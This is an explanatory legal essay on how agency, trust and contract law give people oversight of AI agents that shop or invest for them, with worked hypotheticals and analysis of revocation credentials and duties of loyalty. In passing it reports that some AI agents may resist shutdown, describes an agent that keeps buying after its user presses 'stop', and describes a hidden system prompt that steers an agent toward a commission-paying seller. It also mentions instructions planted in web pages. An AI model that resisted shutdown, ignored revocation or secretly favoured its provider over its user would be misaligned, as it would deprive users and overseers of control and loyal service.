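# How law and contract can give people oversight of AI agents that act for them or manage their assets

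## What oversight means when software acts for someone

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as buying, writing or paying, to reach a goal that someone gives it. OpenAI released its first one, Operator, in January 2025. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes how it typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser to order groceries and book flights. The law has long had rules for people who act on behalf of others, including who gives the orders and who pays when something goes wrong. Nearly all of those rules assume that the one acting is a person or a company. Software is neither, so anyone who wants oversight of an AI agent has to find a person or company that owes it to them, and then work out which body of law that duty comes from.

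Suppose Mara opens a shopping app and tells its AI agent to buy her a laptop for under $500. The company that supplies the AI agent, or the model inside it, is the provider. Mara is the user, since she instructs the AI agent directly. She is also the deployer (whoever puts an AI agent to work) and the beneficiary (whoever it works for). The counterparties (the parties the AI agent deals with) are an online shop and the bank that issued her card. Mara has a contract with the provider, because she accepted its terms of service, and another with her bank. If the purchase goes through, she will normally have one with the shop too. The shop and the provider may have no contract with each other.

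Jonas is in a weaker position. He is the beneficiary of a $400,000 trust, and a trust company, as trustee, holds the money and must manage it for him. The trust company invests it using an AI agent licensed from a software firm. The software firm is therefore the provider, the trust company is both deployer and user, and the counterparties are brokers and funds. The licence is between the software firm and the trust company. Jonas has no contract with the software firm, gives the agent no instructions and may not know it exists. He does have a claim against the trust company, which comes from the trust rather than from a contract he made.

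Oversight, for either of them, means some mix of five powers:

1. to instruct: to set the task and its limits, and to change them while the work is going on;
2. to be informed: to learn what the AI agent can do, what it is doing and what it has done;
3. to approve or veto: to make a particular step wait for a yes, or to forbid it;
4. to stop: to end the work, or to cut off access to the money and accounts it needs;
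5. to recover losses: to get money from someone when the work goes wrong.

A person can have one of these without the others. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* columnist whose AI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs. A chance to approve the order would have helped him more than a right to complain afterwards. A power to stop an agent is also almost useless without information. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960, in a passage that Kolt quotes, that if a machine acts so fast and irrevocably that nobody has the data to step in before it finishes, people had better be sure that they gave it the purpose they really wanted.

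### Why delegating is risky

Delegation creates what economists call the principal-agent problem. The person who delegates knows less than the person who acts, and the two want somewhat different things. An employer, for example, knows less about a job candidate's weaknesses than the candidate does, and after hiring them cannot easily tell whether the job was done well. Close supervision narrows this gap in knowledge, but it takes time and money, and too much of it defeats the purpose of delegating.

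Kolt argues that AI agents reproduce the problem, as Mara's errand shows. She cannot know beforehand how well the AI agent compares laptops, and when a $480 machine arrives, she cannot tell from it whether a better one was on sale for $430. There may also be a conflict of interest. Software has no financial interests of its own, but its provider does, and the provider may earn a commission from some shops and not from others. Even if nobody has a stake in the choice, the AI agent may pursue the goal as Mara worded it and not as she meant it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Kolt quotes, observes that AI systems often push whatever the stated objective omits to an extreme value. Mara mentioned a price but not battery life, so the AI agent could choose a laptop with a very short battery life.

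Computer scientists have worked on that last difficulty for years under the name "value alignment". According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), they have paid much less attention to loyalty and to the third parties an AI agent deals with, both of which lawyers regard as central.

Jonas faces the problem twice, because the trust company knows more than he does about how it invests his money, and the software firm knows more than the trust company about how the AI agent picks investments. He has no legal relationship with the software firm, which is the best-informed party.

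### What lawyers mean by agency

Economists use the word "agency" more broadly than lawyers do. Michael Jensen and William Meckling's classic 1976 definition covers anyone who engages another person to perform a service and lets that person make some of the decisions. In law, an agent represents the principal, so the agent's actions can change the principal's legal position, for instance by committing the principal to a purchase.

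The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a digest of case law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, is the standard statement of the rules in the United States. It is not a statute, but it carries great weight, as Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting, explains in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*; seven states have codified much of their agency law, and even there courts often reach the same results as they would under the common law.

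Section 1.01 defines agency as a fiduciary relationship. It arises when one person, the principal, "manifests assent" to another person, the legal agent, acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the legal agent agrees. In *Defining agency and its scope*, DeMott (2015) stresses that a relationship is agency only if every element is present.

Both the principal and the legal agent must assent to the relationship, and the principal must show that assent in words or conduct. Formalities are rarely needed. The Ninth Circuit's *Agent and Principal*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, allows for an oral agreement and for a legal agent who works unpaid. The label the parties choose does not determine whether an agency relationship exists.

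To act on a principal's behalf, an agent must represent the principal. Doing something that happens to benefit another person is not enough. DeMott describes the legal agent as an extension of the principal and says the agent interprets instructions according to what the principal wants now.

Control is the element that matters most for oversight. The Restatement's official comments, which Desai and Riedl quote, say that the principal must always be able to assess the legal agent's performance, give instructions and end the relationship. Those abilities correspond closely to three of the five powers. Without them there is no agency, even if the helper is loyal. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), the sponsors of a California ballot measure wanted to defend it on appeal after state officials declined to. The majority held that they could not do so as agents of the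 state because they "answer to no one": nobody could review their arguments or remove them, and they owed the people of California no fiduciary duty. Four dissenting justices replied that voters supervise elected officials hardly more closely between elections. Judges can therefore differ over how much control is enough. The Restatement concedes that control is never complete, since "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands".

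A fiduciary must put the other person's interests before its own within the relationship. In an agency relationship, this duty follows from the relationship's structure, and a clause disclaiming it fails if the rest of the agreement creates an agency. It is disputed who, if anyone, owes this duty to the user of an AI agent.

### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

Section 1.01 of the Restatement describes agency as a relationship between one person and another, and software is not a person. According to a comment to section 1.04, "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." A legal agent must be able to hold rights and owe obligations, which companies and governments can do and programs cannot. This requirement is not a test of intelligence. Even a child who could not make a binding contract alone can, as a legal agent, bind an adult principal. DeMott's *Agency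 Law in Cyberspace* classes programs with typewriters, calculators and fax machines.

An employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee who went off on a "frolic" of their own, but DeMott writes that agency law gives the user of a malfunctioning program no such excuse, even if neither the user nor the designer foresaw the malfunction. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent", but its official commentary also calls such a program a tool of the person who uses it. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised a customer a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what one of its "agents, servants, or representatives" had said.

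Desai and Riedl add two reasons for not treating AI agents as legal agents. Software cannot consent, so no agency relationship can form. Agency law also relies on the threat of lawsuits, lost pay and punitive damages to deter misconduct, and these threats do not deter software. But they do see an advantage in software, because a developer can build an AI agent to report certain facts and leave it little room to do otherwise, whereas a human legal agent under the same duty can keep quiet.

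Not everyone accepts the rule, and the Restatement qualifies it with the words "at present". Kolt points out that the Restatement cites only one article in support and omits earlier scholarship on the other side. John Fischer argued in 1997 that a computer used as someone would use a human agent should get the same legal treatment. Matthew Scherer argued in 2018 that agency law already covers helpers who use discretion and even defy their instructions. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* (2020), expects autonomous systems to test who or what can count as a person. Samir Chopra and Laurence White suggest that the case for applying agency law grows with the software's autonomy. Simon Chesterman notes, however, that a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. Agency law would then stop helping when an AI system strays furthest from its instructions.

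Chesterman's objection seems the hardest to answer, although it looks different from Mara's position. If the AI agent bought a $900 laptop, she might like to treat the software as a legal agent that disobeyed her and disown the deal, but she would then be left with a claim against something that owns nothing. The present rule helps oversight because it directs claims at people and companies that can be sued.

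The trust company plainly uses the AI agent that invests Jonas's money, so that AI agent is the company's instrument. It is less clear whose instrument Mara's AI agent is. She gives the order, but the provider typically runs the software on its own machines and can change it overnight. Calling the AI agent her instrument helps explain why the shop can seek payment from her, but it doesn't settle what the provider owes her. The first place to check that will usually be the provider's terms of service. Desai and Riedl expect those terms to say that the software is not guaranteed to work perfectly, as software terms generally do.

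### Agency, trust and contract

In an agency relationship, the principal directs the legal agent, which must stay within the authority it was given and obey lawful instructions, including new ones that arrive partway through the task. It must also make reasonable efforts to tell the principal about facts that matter to them. It needs the principal's consent to do anything that would otherwise be disloyal, such as taking a payment from the seller when buying for the principal, and that consent is valid only if the legal agent has dealt fairly and disclosed the material facts. The principal can revoke the legal agent's authority at any time, even if doing so breaches a contract, but a counterparty that reasonably believes the authority continues may still hold the principal to a deal.

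In a trust, the trustee decides. "A trustee is not an agent", the Supreme Court wrote in *Taylor v. Davis* (1884). Two trustees of land at Cairo, Illinois, had promised a former trustee that they would use trust money to pay what the trust owed him. The Court held them personally liable for $12,957.57, because a trustee "has no principal" whom the contract could bind instead. For the same reason, Jonas is not liable on the trust company's contracts, but he cannot control them either. A trustee acts in place of the beneficiary, who ordinarily cannot tell it what to buy. The beneficiary can hold the trustee to account by asking for information and by going to court to block a breach of trust, remove the trustee or make it restore what the trust lost. Some trustees, which the Restatement calls agent-trustees, are hybrids, because the person who set up the trust or a beneficiary keeps control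 over them.

In an ordinary contract, each side is entitled to what it bargained for and may look after its own interests, but it must act in good faith. In the Seventh Circuit case *Market Street Associates Limited Partnership v. Frey* (1991), a lease let the tenant buy the property cheaply if the landlord refused a request for financing. The landlord refused, and the tenant tried to buy. The court sent the case to trial on whether the tenant had deliberately exploited the landlord's ignorance of the clause, which would have been bad faith. But contractual good faith does not include a general duty of candour, so a contract can bind someone who never learned a material fact that the other side knew. By contrast, DeMott points out that a principal's consent to an agent's disloyalty is not valid if the agent withheld such a fact.

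| Power | Agency: the principal | Trust: the beneficiary | Contract: either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| To instruct | Yes, at any time | No, unless the trust document allows it | Only as agreed |
| To be informed | Yes, of material facts | Yes, about the trust and its accounts | Mostly as agreed |
| To approve or veto | Yes, by instruction; disloyal acts need informed consent | No general veto | Only as agreed |
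| To stop | Yes, by revoking authority | By asking a court | As the terms allow, or after a serious breach |
| To recover losses | Yes, for breach of duty | Yes, usually by having the trustee repay the trust | Yes, for breach, subject to any valid limits in the terms |

Two people can have more than one of these relationships at once. A stockbroker who lends a client money is the client's legal agent when placing orders and the client's creditor when calling in the loan, and as creditor may sell the client's shares against the client's wishes. A provider could likewise owe Mara an agent's duties for part of what it does and only contractual duties for the rest. Unless she can show the elements of section 1.01, her relationship with the provider belongs in the right-hand column, where every power except the last depends largely on terms the provider wrote. Jonas's relationship with the trust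 company belongs in the middle column, while his relationship with the software firm by default fits none of the columns.

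## Granting, limiting and withdrawing an AI agent's authority

A principal directs a legal agent by giving it authority, and agency law has settled rules on how that authority starts, how far it reaches and when it ends. Those rules don't cover software, but courts may apply them to AI agents by analogy. The rules would apply in full if the AI agent's provider were itself the user's legal agent. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, a guide for companies that build shopping agents, Stern and Greenwood say a court could find that the provider is the user's legal agent, depending on how the user set up the AI agent and which terms she accepted.

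### What an instruction authorises

Actual authority is the power a principal has really given. Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, a legal agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from the principal's words or conduct that the principal wants the act done. Because the belief must be reasonable when the agent acts, authority can end before anyone withdraws it. Suppose Mara sends a human assistant to buy the laptop and then mentions that her employer has just given her one. Under section 3.09, the assistant's authority ends once the assistant ought to conclude that Mara no longer wants the purchase.

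An instruction also covers steps it does not mention. Section 2.02, which the online casebook *Agency Law* reproduces, extends authority to whatever the principal's words imply and to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as the legal agent reasonably understands them. In the casebook's example, buying parts is plainly incidental to an order to fix the brakes, but opening a laboratory to develop new brakes is not. If the legal agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning governs; otherwise, a reasonable reading does.

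Under that standard, Mara's AI agent could give the shop her address and pay for ordinary delivery. It is less clear whether delivery and sales tax count toward the $500, whether a refurbished machine is acceptable, or whether the AI agent may buy a $479 laptop that comes with a $15-a-month support plan. Mara could settle each point in a sentence if she anticipated it.

The gaps in an instruction grow as its goal becomes more ambitious. Kolt borrows an example from the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, in which a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Kolt asks whether any platform will do, whether the instruction carries unstated limits, when the AI agent must report back or ask for consent, and whether it may delegate. Section 2.02 helps with some of these questions. Buying stock and paying sellers' fees are incidental to the goal,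 and the $100,000 reads naturally as a ceiling, so borrowing another $50,000 would exceed it. It is less clear whether the AI agent may put the whole sum into one product. Most people would expect a human legal agent to ask first, but the user asked for a tenfold return, which hardly anyone makes in a few months without taking large risks.

A court could judge the AI agent's choice by what a reasonable person would have understood from the same words. This would apply the section by analogy, because the section concerns what a legal agent actually understood, and here no person read the instruction.

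Hard limits, such as a spending cap or a list of approved sellers, remove some but not all of the guesswork. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that an AI agent running an online business could keep to a value ceiling and a list of approved counterparties and still mislead customers about prices.

### How an AI agent's purchase binds its user

A shop that has sold something to Mara's AI agent does not need to prove that the agent had authority, because electronic commerce statutes treat what the software does as the act of a person. In the United States the main text is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), which every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

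Three sections matter here:

- Section 2 defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or to respond to electronic records, without an individual's review.
- Under section 9, an electronic record belongs to a person if it was that person's act. According to the official comment, a person's acts include those of the person's electronic agent. One of its examples is a computer that issues a purchase order when it receives certain information about stock levels.
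- Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. The comment traces the intention that contract law requires to "the programing and use of the machine".

The drafters were thinking of software that follows preset rules. But they also foresaw programs that could act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts free to read the definition of an electronic agent to include such programs.

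The Act's main weakness for a user who wants control is how little it covers. It removes obstacles to electronic dealing without changing the substance of contract law, so it contains no rule on spending limits or on what happens when software exceeds them. It also fits hosted AI agents imperfectly. The comment to section 9 refers to "the person operating or programing the machine", and in its stock-ordering example the computer belongs to the buyer, but Mara's provider programs the AI agent and runs it on its own servers. Mara probably counts as operating it by giving the order, since the laptop is for her and the order carries her name, but the wording leaves room for argument.

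The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) drafted its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* with hosted systems in mind. It adopted the model law in July 2024 and later published it with a guide. The model law is a template for national legislation and has no force until a country enacts it. Under article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing what an automated system does. If they have not, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". According to the guide, this is the person with the strongest link to the action, judged by factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and who benefits. Most of these factors point to Mara for the laptop and to the trust company for Jonas's investments. As trustee, the trust company is also normally bound by the contracts it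 makes. The model law leaves any claim that Mara or the trust company has against the system's supplier to other law.

Under article 7, a party has no defence merely because an automated action surprised it. Article 8 softens this rule, but it is optional because some of those who worked on the text thought existing law was enough. Where a country enacts article 8, the counterparty cannot rely on an automated action if the party to whom it is attributed could not reasonably have expected it and the counterparty knew, or should have known, that this party did not expect it.

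Suppose Mara sets a $500 limit and her AI agent buys a $900 laptop. Her limit gives her a fair case on the first condition, but she would probably fail on the second, because a $900 laptop at its normal price would look like any other sale to the shop. She would have a stronger case on the second condition if the agent had ordered 90 laptops, or if the order had included her $500 limit in a form the shop's system could read. Users therefore have better legal protection when their AI agents pass their limits on to counterparties.

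The parties can agree to exclude article 8 unless consumer protection law prevents it. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard clauses for business-to-business contracts in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The clauses are for the European Law Institute, a body that proposes legal reforms. The institute has not yet approved them, but in 2025 it adopted separate model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts.

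### When the AI agent makes the mistake

Section 10(2) of the Uniform Act seems at first to give Mara the protection she needs. It lets an individual avoid the effect of an error they made in dealing with "the electronic agent of another person", if that software gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must promptly tell the other party, take reasonable steps to return anything received, and not have used or benefited from it. A contract cannot remove this right. It would help a shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a website with no confirmation screen.

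Stern and Greenwood read the section more broadly. They say customers can reverse a purchase that their own AI agent got wrong, such as 100 self-heating mugs instead of one, if the AI agent offered no way to catch the error. The text does not easily support that reading. The individual must have made the error, and official comment 4 confines the rule to human error, classing a mistake by the software as a "system error" that falls under other rules. The software must also belong to the other party, who receives the notice and gets the goods back. When Mara buys a laptop, the other party is the shop, and the AI agent that made the mistake does not belong to it.

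Mara might have an argument if she mistyped her own instruction and a court treated the AI agent as the provider's. Even then, the section would require her to return the laptop to the provider, which did not sell it.

Section 10(1) helps Mara if she and the shop agreed on a security procedure to detect errors, her side followed it, and the shop didn't but would have caught the error if it had. The ordinary law of mistake covers all other cases. The official comments include a case similar to hers, in which a buyer orders 100 widgets and the buyer's own computer system changes the order to 1,000.

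The law of mistake is demanding. According to Stern and Greenwood, the mistake must concern a basic assumption of the contract and have a material effect that harms the person who made it, and that person must not bear the risk of it. The other party must also have known or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. They give the example of an AI agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer whose conference is in Paris, Texas. The French hotel would normally have no reason to suspect a mistake, unless the agent included a note mentioning a conference in Texas. Even then, the provider's terms may place the risk of such errors on the customer, and a court might hold that anyone who uses an AI agent accepts some risk that it will misread an instruction.

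Their practical advice does not depend on their reading of section 10(2). They recommend that providers let customers review and correct a purchase before it becomes final. Such a review would have stopped the order for 100 mugs, but it can also count against the customer. Someone who sees the error and lets it pass has arguably ratified the purchase, meaning adopted it after the fact.

### Why a counterparty may rely on authority that has ended

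Under section 3.10 of the Restatement, a revocation takes effect when the legal agent has notice of it. Apparent authority protects a counterparty who has not heard of the revocation by then.

Apparent authority exists when a counterparty reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for a principal and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. A legal agent cannot create it just by claiming it. Stern and Greenwood give the example of a bar manager who tells a supplier that she is authorized to buy new products for the bar. Under the American Law Institute's test, her statement alone would not give her apparent authority, but the bar's decision to make her its manager might.

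Mara could create the same impression by linking the AI agent to her account at the shop, or by paying for its earlier orders without complaint. The provider's advertisements would not count unless Mara had adopted them. If the AI agent clicks through the shop's website as a person would, the shop may think it is dealing with Mara herself. The shop then has no belief about anyone's authority to act for her, so it would have to argue that the order was her own act.

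Under section 3.11, the end of actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the counterparty can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority. In the English case *Drew v Nunn* (1879), which Blycha and colleagues cite, a husband had represented to a trader that his wife could buy on his account. He became insane, which ended her actual authority, but the trader had no notice of this and kept supplying her. The court held the husband liable for the goods. The rule is partly practical, because the principal created the impression of authority and is usually better placed than the trader to correct it.

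### Ten minutes in Mara's purchase

At 10:00 Mara presses "stop" in the provider's app to withdraw her AI agent's authority. The agent keeps running and buys a $480 laptop at 10:05. The seller learns of the withdrawal at 10:10.

| Rule | Does the purchase bind Mara? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agency law, if the provider is her legal agent | Yes, if her earlier words or conduct gave it apparent authority | The seller has notice before 10:05 |
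| Agency law by analogy, if the AI agent is only software | Probably, on the same condition | The same, or a court declines to draw the analogy |
| Uniform Act, sections 9 and 14 | Probably, as the act of her electronic agent | A court finds that it was no longer her tool after 10:00 |
| UNCITRAL, article 7 | Probably, as the person with the strongest link to the purchase | The provider's control after 10:00 outweighs her link |
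| UNCITRAL, article 8, where enacted | Yes, if article 7 attributes the purchase to her | The seller knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it |

Mara probably has to pay under all of these rules, although she did what the app asked of her. Her best argument is under the rules on attribution. Neither the Uniform Act nor the model law has a provision on revocation, so she could argue that after 10:00 she was no longer using the AI agent and that the provider alone was operating it. The seller would answer that she started the agent and that the order was exactly what she had asked for. Her case is weaker under apparent authority and article 8, because both depend on what the seller knew or should have known at 10:05.

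A small change in the timing could therefore decide the case. Suppose Mara also e-mailed the seller, and the message arrived at 10:04 but an employee didn't open it until 10:10. Under section 15 of the Uniform Act, a recipient receives a message once it enters a system the recipient designated or uses for messages of that type, even if nobody has read it. Mara could then argue that the seller had notice a minute before the sale. A message sent to an address the seller keeps for something else might not count as received. Section 15 also does not settle whether receipt amounts to notice under agency law.

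Telling the seller also matters because, under section 2.05 of the Restatement, people can be liable for a transaction they never appeared to authorise if they knew that a counterparty believed it was theirs and might act on that belief, and took no reasonable steps to correct it. A seller that ships the laptop at 10:20 because it believes the purchase is hers could rely on this section. Telling her bank that the AI agent is no longer authorised is a separate step, which affects who bears the payment.

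If Mara has to pay the seller, she can still try to recover the money from the provider. If the provider is her legal agent, it breached section 8.09 by acting outside its authority. If not, her claim depends on what the terms of service promise about the stop button. Jonas could not use such a button, because only the trust company, which granted the AI agent's authority over his $400,000, can withdraw it.

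### Authority passed on to other AI agents

An AI agent may hand part of a task to another AI agent. Mara's agent could ask a second company's agent to find discount codes, and that agent could ask a third to test them at the checkout. In agency law, a legal agent may appoint a subagent only if it has actual or apparent authority to do so. Under section 3.15 of the Restatement, the subagent owes duties to both the principal and the appointing legal agent, who is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

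If Mara's provider were her legal agent and had appointed the second company in this way, it would be responsible to her for that company's conduct. The AI agents themselves cannot be subagents, for the same reason they cannot be legal agents. If none of the companies is a legal agent, section 3.15 is only an analogy. Mara's claim is then mainly against the provider, under its terms, and she may have no contract with anyone further down the chain.

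Revocation becomes harder too. Mara's "stop" at 10:00 reaches the provider's AI agent but may go no further. Blycha and colleagues report that Kolt cites the observation that stopping one AI agent may require intervening with each agent below it. He adds that some AI agents may be able to resist being shut down, and that in high-stakes work a shutdown may cause large losses. The AI AGENT Act has its own rules on revocation and sub-delegation.

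### Credentials that carry a revocation

One technical answer is to require every AI agent in the chain to show a signed digital credential each time it acts, so that others can check its authority. Mara's credential might let her agent buy one laptop from a shop, for up to $500, within a short time. The agent could issue narrower credentials to other agents, but never wider ones. Cancelling the original credential would cancel every credential derived from it.

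Blycha and colleagues work this out in detail in the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, a design published in November 2026. They leave the full technical specification for presenting and checking credentials to future work. They argue that existing protocols can show that a program has technical permission to use a service, but not which person is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly gave it authority.

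In their design, an independent registry records each AI agent and ties it to an identified person or company. A separate component, which they call a legal interlock, sits outside the AI model and checks each legally significant act against machine-readable terms before it happens. It can allow the act, refuse it or refer it to a human. Before dealing with an AI agent, a counterparty checks that:

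- the AI agent is on the registry;
- the legal documents behind its authority are signed and sealed;
- its credential is genuine and has not expired;
- a credential passed down from another AI agent stays within the limits of the original;
- nobody has recorded a revocation.

When a principal revokes an AI agent's authority, a central service sends the revocation to the agent's interlock. Every credential derived from the cancelled one also becomes invalid, so AI agents further down the chain of delegation lose their authority without a separate instruction. The network also sends the revocation to the interlocks of counterparties, which then refuse to deal with the agent. The network records when the authority legally ended and when the software stopped, so that a court can measure the gap. Where a full stop would do too much harm, the principal can narrow the agent's authority instead.

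An expiry date limits how long a credential can be used if a revocation does not arrive in time. After a revocation is sent, a counterparty that checks can rely on the credential only until the revocation arrives or the credential expires, whichever comes first. In Mara's case, the revocation takes ten minutes to arrive. If the credential has an hour left when she revokes it, the purchase at 10:05 goes through. If it has two minutes left, the seller's system refuses the purchase, even though the revocation has not yet arrived. Short-lived credentials need constant renewal, so an AI agent that loses its connection for a few minutes has to stop work.

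The design would also change the legal position, because apparent authority requires a reasonable belief that the agent has authority. Blycha and colleagues argue that a counterparty that had agreed to check credentials, but accepted one that failed, would struggle to show that it had reasonably relied on that credential. The contract could also provide that a revocation sent through the network counts as notice from the moment it is recorded. Blycha and colleagues accept that a recorded revocation would count as notice to people outside any such contract only if legislation provided for it.

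Some evidence supports putting the rules outside the model. Blycha and colleagues describe work by Kereopa-Yorke and Praino, who put a fixed layer of software between users and four leading AI models that gave public-sector advice in two Australian states. Across about 12,600 scored responses, the layer improved every model. But the system only answered single questions and took no actions. In an earlier study of a similar system, Kereopa-Yorke and other colleagues did not test what happened when an entry in its list of authoritative sources expired or a policy changed, which would have been the closest parallel to revoking an agent's authority.

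The greatest difficulty with the design is how much counterparties must do. Mara's seller would have to install software that checks credentials, get the registry's public key from a source it trusts, keep its copy of the records up to date and reject orders that fail the checks. To receive revocations as they happen, it would also need to run an interlock and connect it to the network. A shop that skips the checks can still sell to an AI agent whose authority has ended. Sellers currently have little reason to check, since checking costs money and loses sales, while apparent authority often lets a seller who didn't know the authority had ended enforce the sale. That could change if checking became normal practice, because a court might then find it unreasonable for a seller to believe an agent had authority when it could have checked in a moment.

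## Who owes the user a duty of loyalty

A spending cap can keep Mara's AI agent from paying more than $500, but it doesn't control which laptop the agent picks below that price. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Mark Riedl and Deven Desai describe a user who wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys it at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with the seller charging that price. The user gets the item within her limit and may never learn of the cheaper offer.

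A human assistant who did this to Mara would have breached the duty of loyalty, but when an AI agent does it, it is hard to say who is in breach. The software is not a legal person, so it owes her no duty. The shop is on the other side of the sale and may set its own prices. The provider owes her loyalty only if it is her legal agent or if a statute imposes the duty. Otherwise their relationship is an ordinary contract, and the provider may pursue its own interests within the terms it wrote.

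A company can make an AI agent favor one seller through the system prompt, standing instructions that the company adds to whatever the user types and that the user normally cannot read. OpenAI's published rules for its models, in the February 2025 version that Desai and Riedl discuss, give priority to the platform's instructions, then the developer's, then the user's. One approved example was a shop's assistant that declines a request for a competitor's product and offers the shop's own. This is reasonable because the assistant works for the shop. But Desai and Riedl write that an AI agent that treated its own user this way would legally be an agent of the company that deployed it.

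Providers have a motive to write such instructions. Desai and Riedl cite a report that Daydream, an AI shopping service, receives a 20% commission. At that rate a provider would earn $90 on the $450 laptop, while Mara would lose $25.

### What a legal agent owes

Sections 8.01 to 8.12 of the Restatement set out a legal agent's duties and the rule on when a principal's consent excuses disloyalty. The right-hand column shows what each would mean if Mara's provider were her legal agent.

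| Section | Rule | In Mara's purchase, the provider would have to |
|---|---|---|
| 8.01 | Act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship | Choose the $425 laptop over an identical one at $450 |
| 8.02 | Take no material benefit from third parties through the position | Refuse a secret commission |
| 8.03 | Do not deal with the principal as, or for, the other side | Stay out of the shop's service in the same sale |
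| 8.04 | Do not compete with the principal or help competitors | Leave her the last discounted laptop, and not buy it to resell |
| 8.05 | Do not use the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes | Keep her shopping history from advertisers |
| 8.06 | Consent excuses disloyalty if the legal agent acted in good faith, disclosed the material facts and dealt fairly | Explain the commission before asking her to accept it |
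| 8.07 | Keep to any contract with the principal | Honour a promised stop button |
| 8.08 | Use the care, competence and diligence normal for such work | Compare laptops properly |
| 8.09 | Stay within actual authority and obey lawful instructions | Spend no more than $500 |
| 8.10 | Avoid conduct likely to damage the principal's enterprise | Treat sellers decently when acting in her name |
| 8.11 | Pass on facts the principal would want to know | Tell her about the $425 offer |
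| 8.12 | Keep the principal's property separate and account for it | Record what it spent |

Mara never told the AI agent to take the cheaper of two identical machines, but she wouldn't need to tell a human legal agent to do so. Kolt quotes DeMott's point that a fiduciary may not exploit gaps in its instructions for its own gain or a third party's. Riedl and Desai give the traditional example of a buyer who is sent out with $10,000 for 100 widgets, finds them for $9,000, bills the full $10,000 and keeps the difference. The saving belonged to the principal, even though the instruction permitted a price of $10,000.

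The remedy can also exceed the loss, because a legal agent that profits from disloyalty may have to give up the profit. Mara could therefore claim the $90 commission as well as her $25. In an ordinary contract claim, she would have to show that the provider had promised to find the lowest price, or something close to it.

### The control that a user lacks

Agency requires that the principal be able to instruct the legal agent, assess its work and dismiss it. Mara can give instructions by typing an order and dismiss the agent by pressing "stop", but only to a limited extent, and her order may have lower priority than instructions she has never seen. She is poorly placed to assess the work, and she cannot see or change the model's training, the system prompt or the filters that block some requests and answers.

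One company may train an AI agent's model, another may run it on its servers, and a third may build it into an app with its own instructions and tools. The user then adds a request. Agency law expects two parties, a principal and a legal agent who owes the principal undivided loyalty. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest argument that this division of work rules out agency. It argues that none of these companies fits the role of legal agent by itself, and that the user has no contract with most of them.

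Human advisers also answer to employers, but Cheong and colleagues distinguish them from AI agents. A client usually knows that an adviser works for a firm with commercial interests, and the firm cannot alter the adviser's reasoning mid-conversation. An AI agent's provider shapes its reasoning through training and filters, and the user may not know whose interests it serves. Outsiders can also influence the agent by planting instructions in web pages or documents it reads. Cheong and colleagues therefore want companies to tell users plainly that an AI agent is not a fiduciary, much as financial advisers disclose whether they are fiduciaries or brokers.

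Their argument works well against treating the software as the legal agent but is weaker against treating the provider as one. If the company behind the shopping app is the legal agent, the system prompt is part of how that company does its work, like a travel agency's booking software, which customers have never been able to rewrite. A chain of companies does not by itself defeat the claim either. Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that, among humans, the law treats each link in such a chain as a separate pair of principal and agent. Mara would need to show a relationship only with the company whose app she uses, and Stern and Greenwood think a customer could be the principal of such a company.

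Mara could still fail to show that the provider agreed to work under her control. A travel agency normally lets the customer's wishes override its own habits. But a provider that ranks a secret preference above Mara's instruction can argue that it never agreed to her control, so it was not her agent and owed her no loyalty. That result would be perverse, because the providers most determined to put themselves first would have the best defence. A court could avoid it by judging the provider's agreement from its outward conduct, such as an advertisement for "your personal shopper", and ignoring instructions that it kept to itself. But a provider that advertises more cautiously would give the court less evidence of agreement.

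### Rebuilding agency law or borrowing from it

Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, accepts much of this diagnosis but concludes that agency law's existing tools should be reworked and kept in use. Her "shadow principals" are the companies that design, build and market AI agents and have persistent, extensive and hidden, though incomplete, influence over the agents' actions. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, had already used the phrase for a wider group that includes platforms and advertisers. Lee argues that current agency law cannot deal adequately with such companies, and that their presence undermines the law's aims.

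Agency law already has a rule that could be adapted, which requires a legal agent serving two principals in the same matter to get informed consent from both. If a court treated the provider as a second principal, the provider's deal with the $450 seller would become a conflict that Mara had to know about and accept. But the consent rule binds the legal agent, and here the intermediary is software, so an adapted rule would have to hold the provider itself responsible for the conflict. Lawmakers could easily write such a rule, but it would be a considerable step for a court that started from the Restatement.

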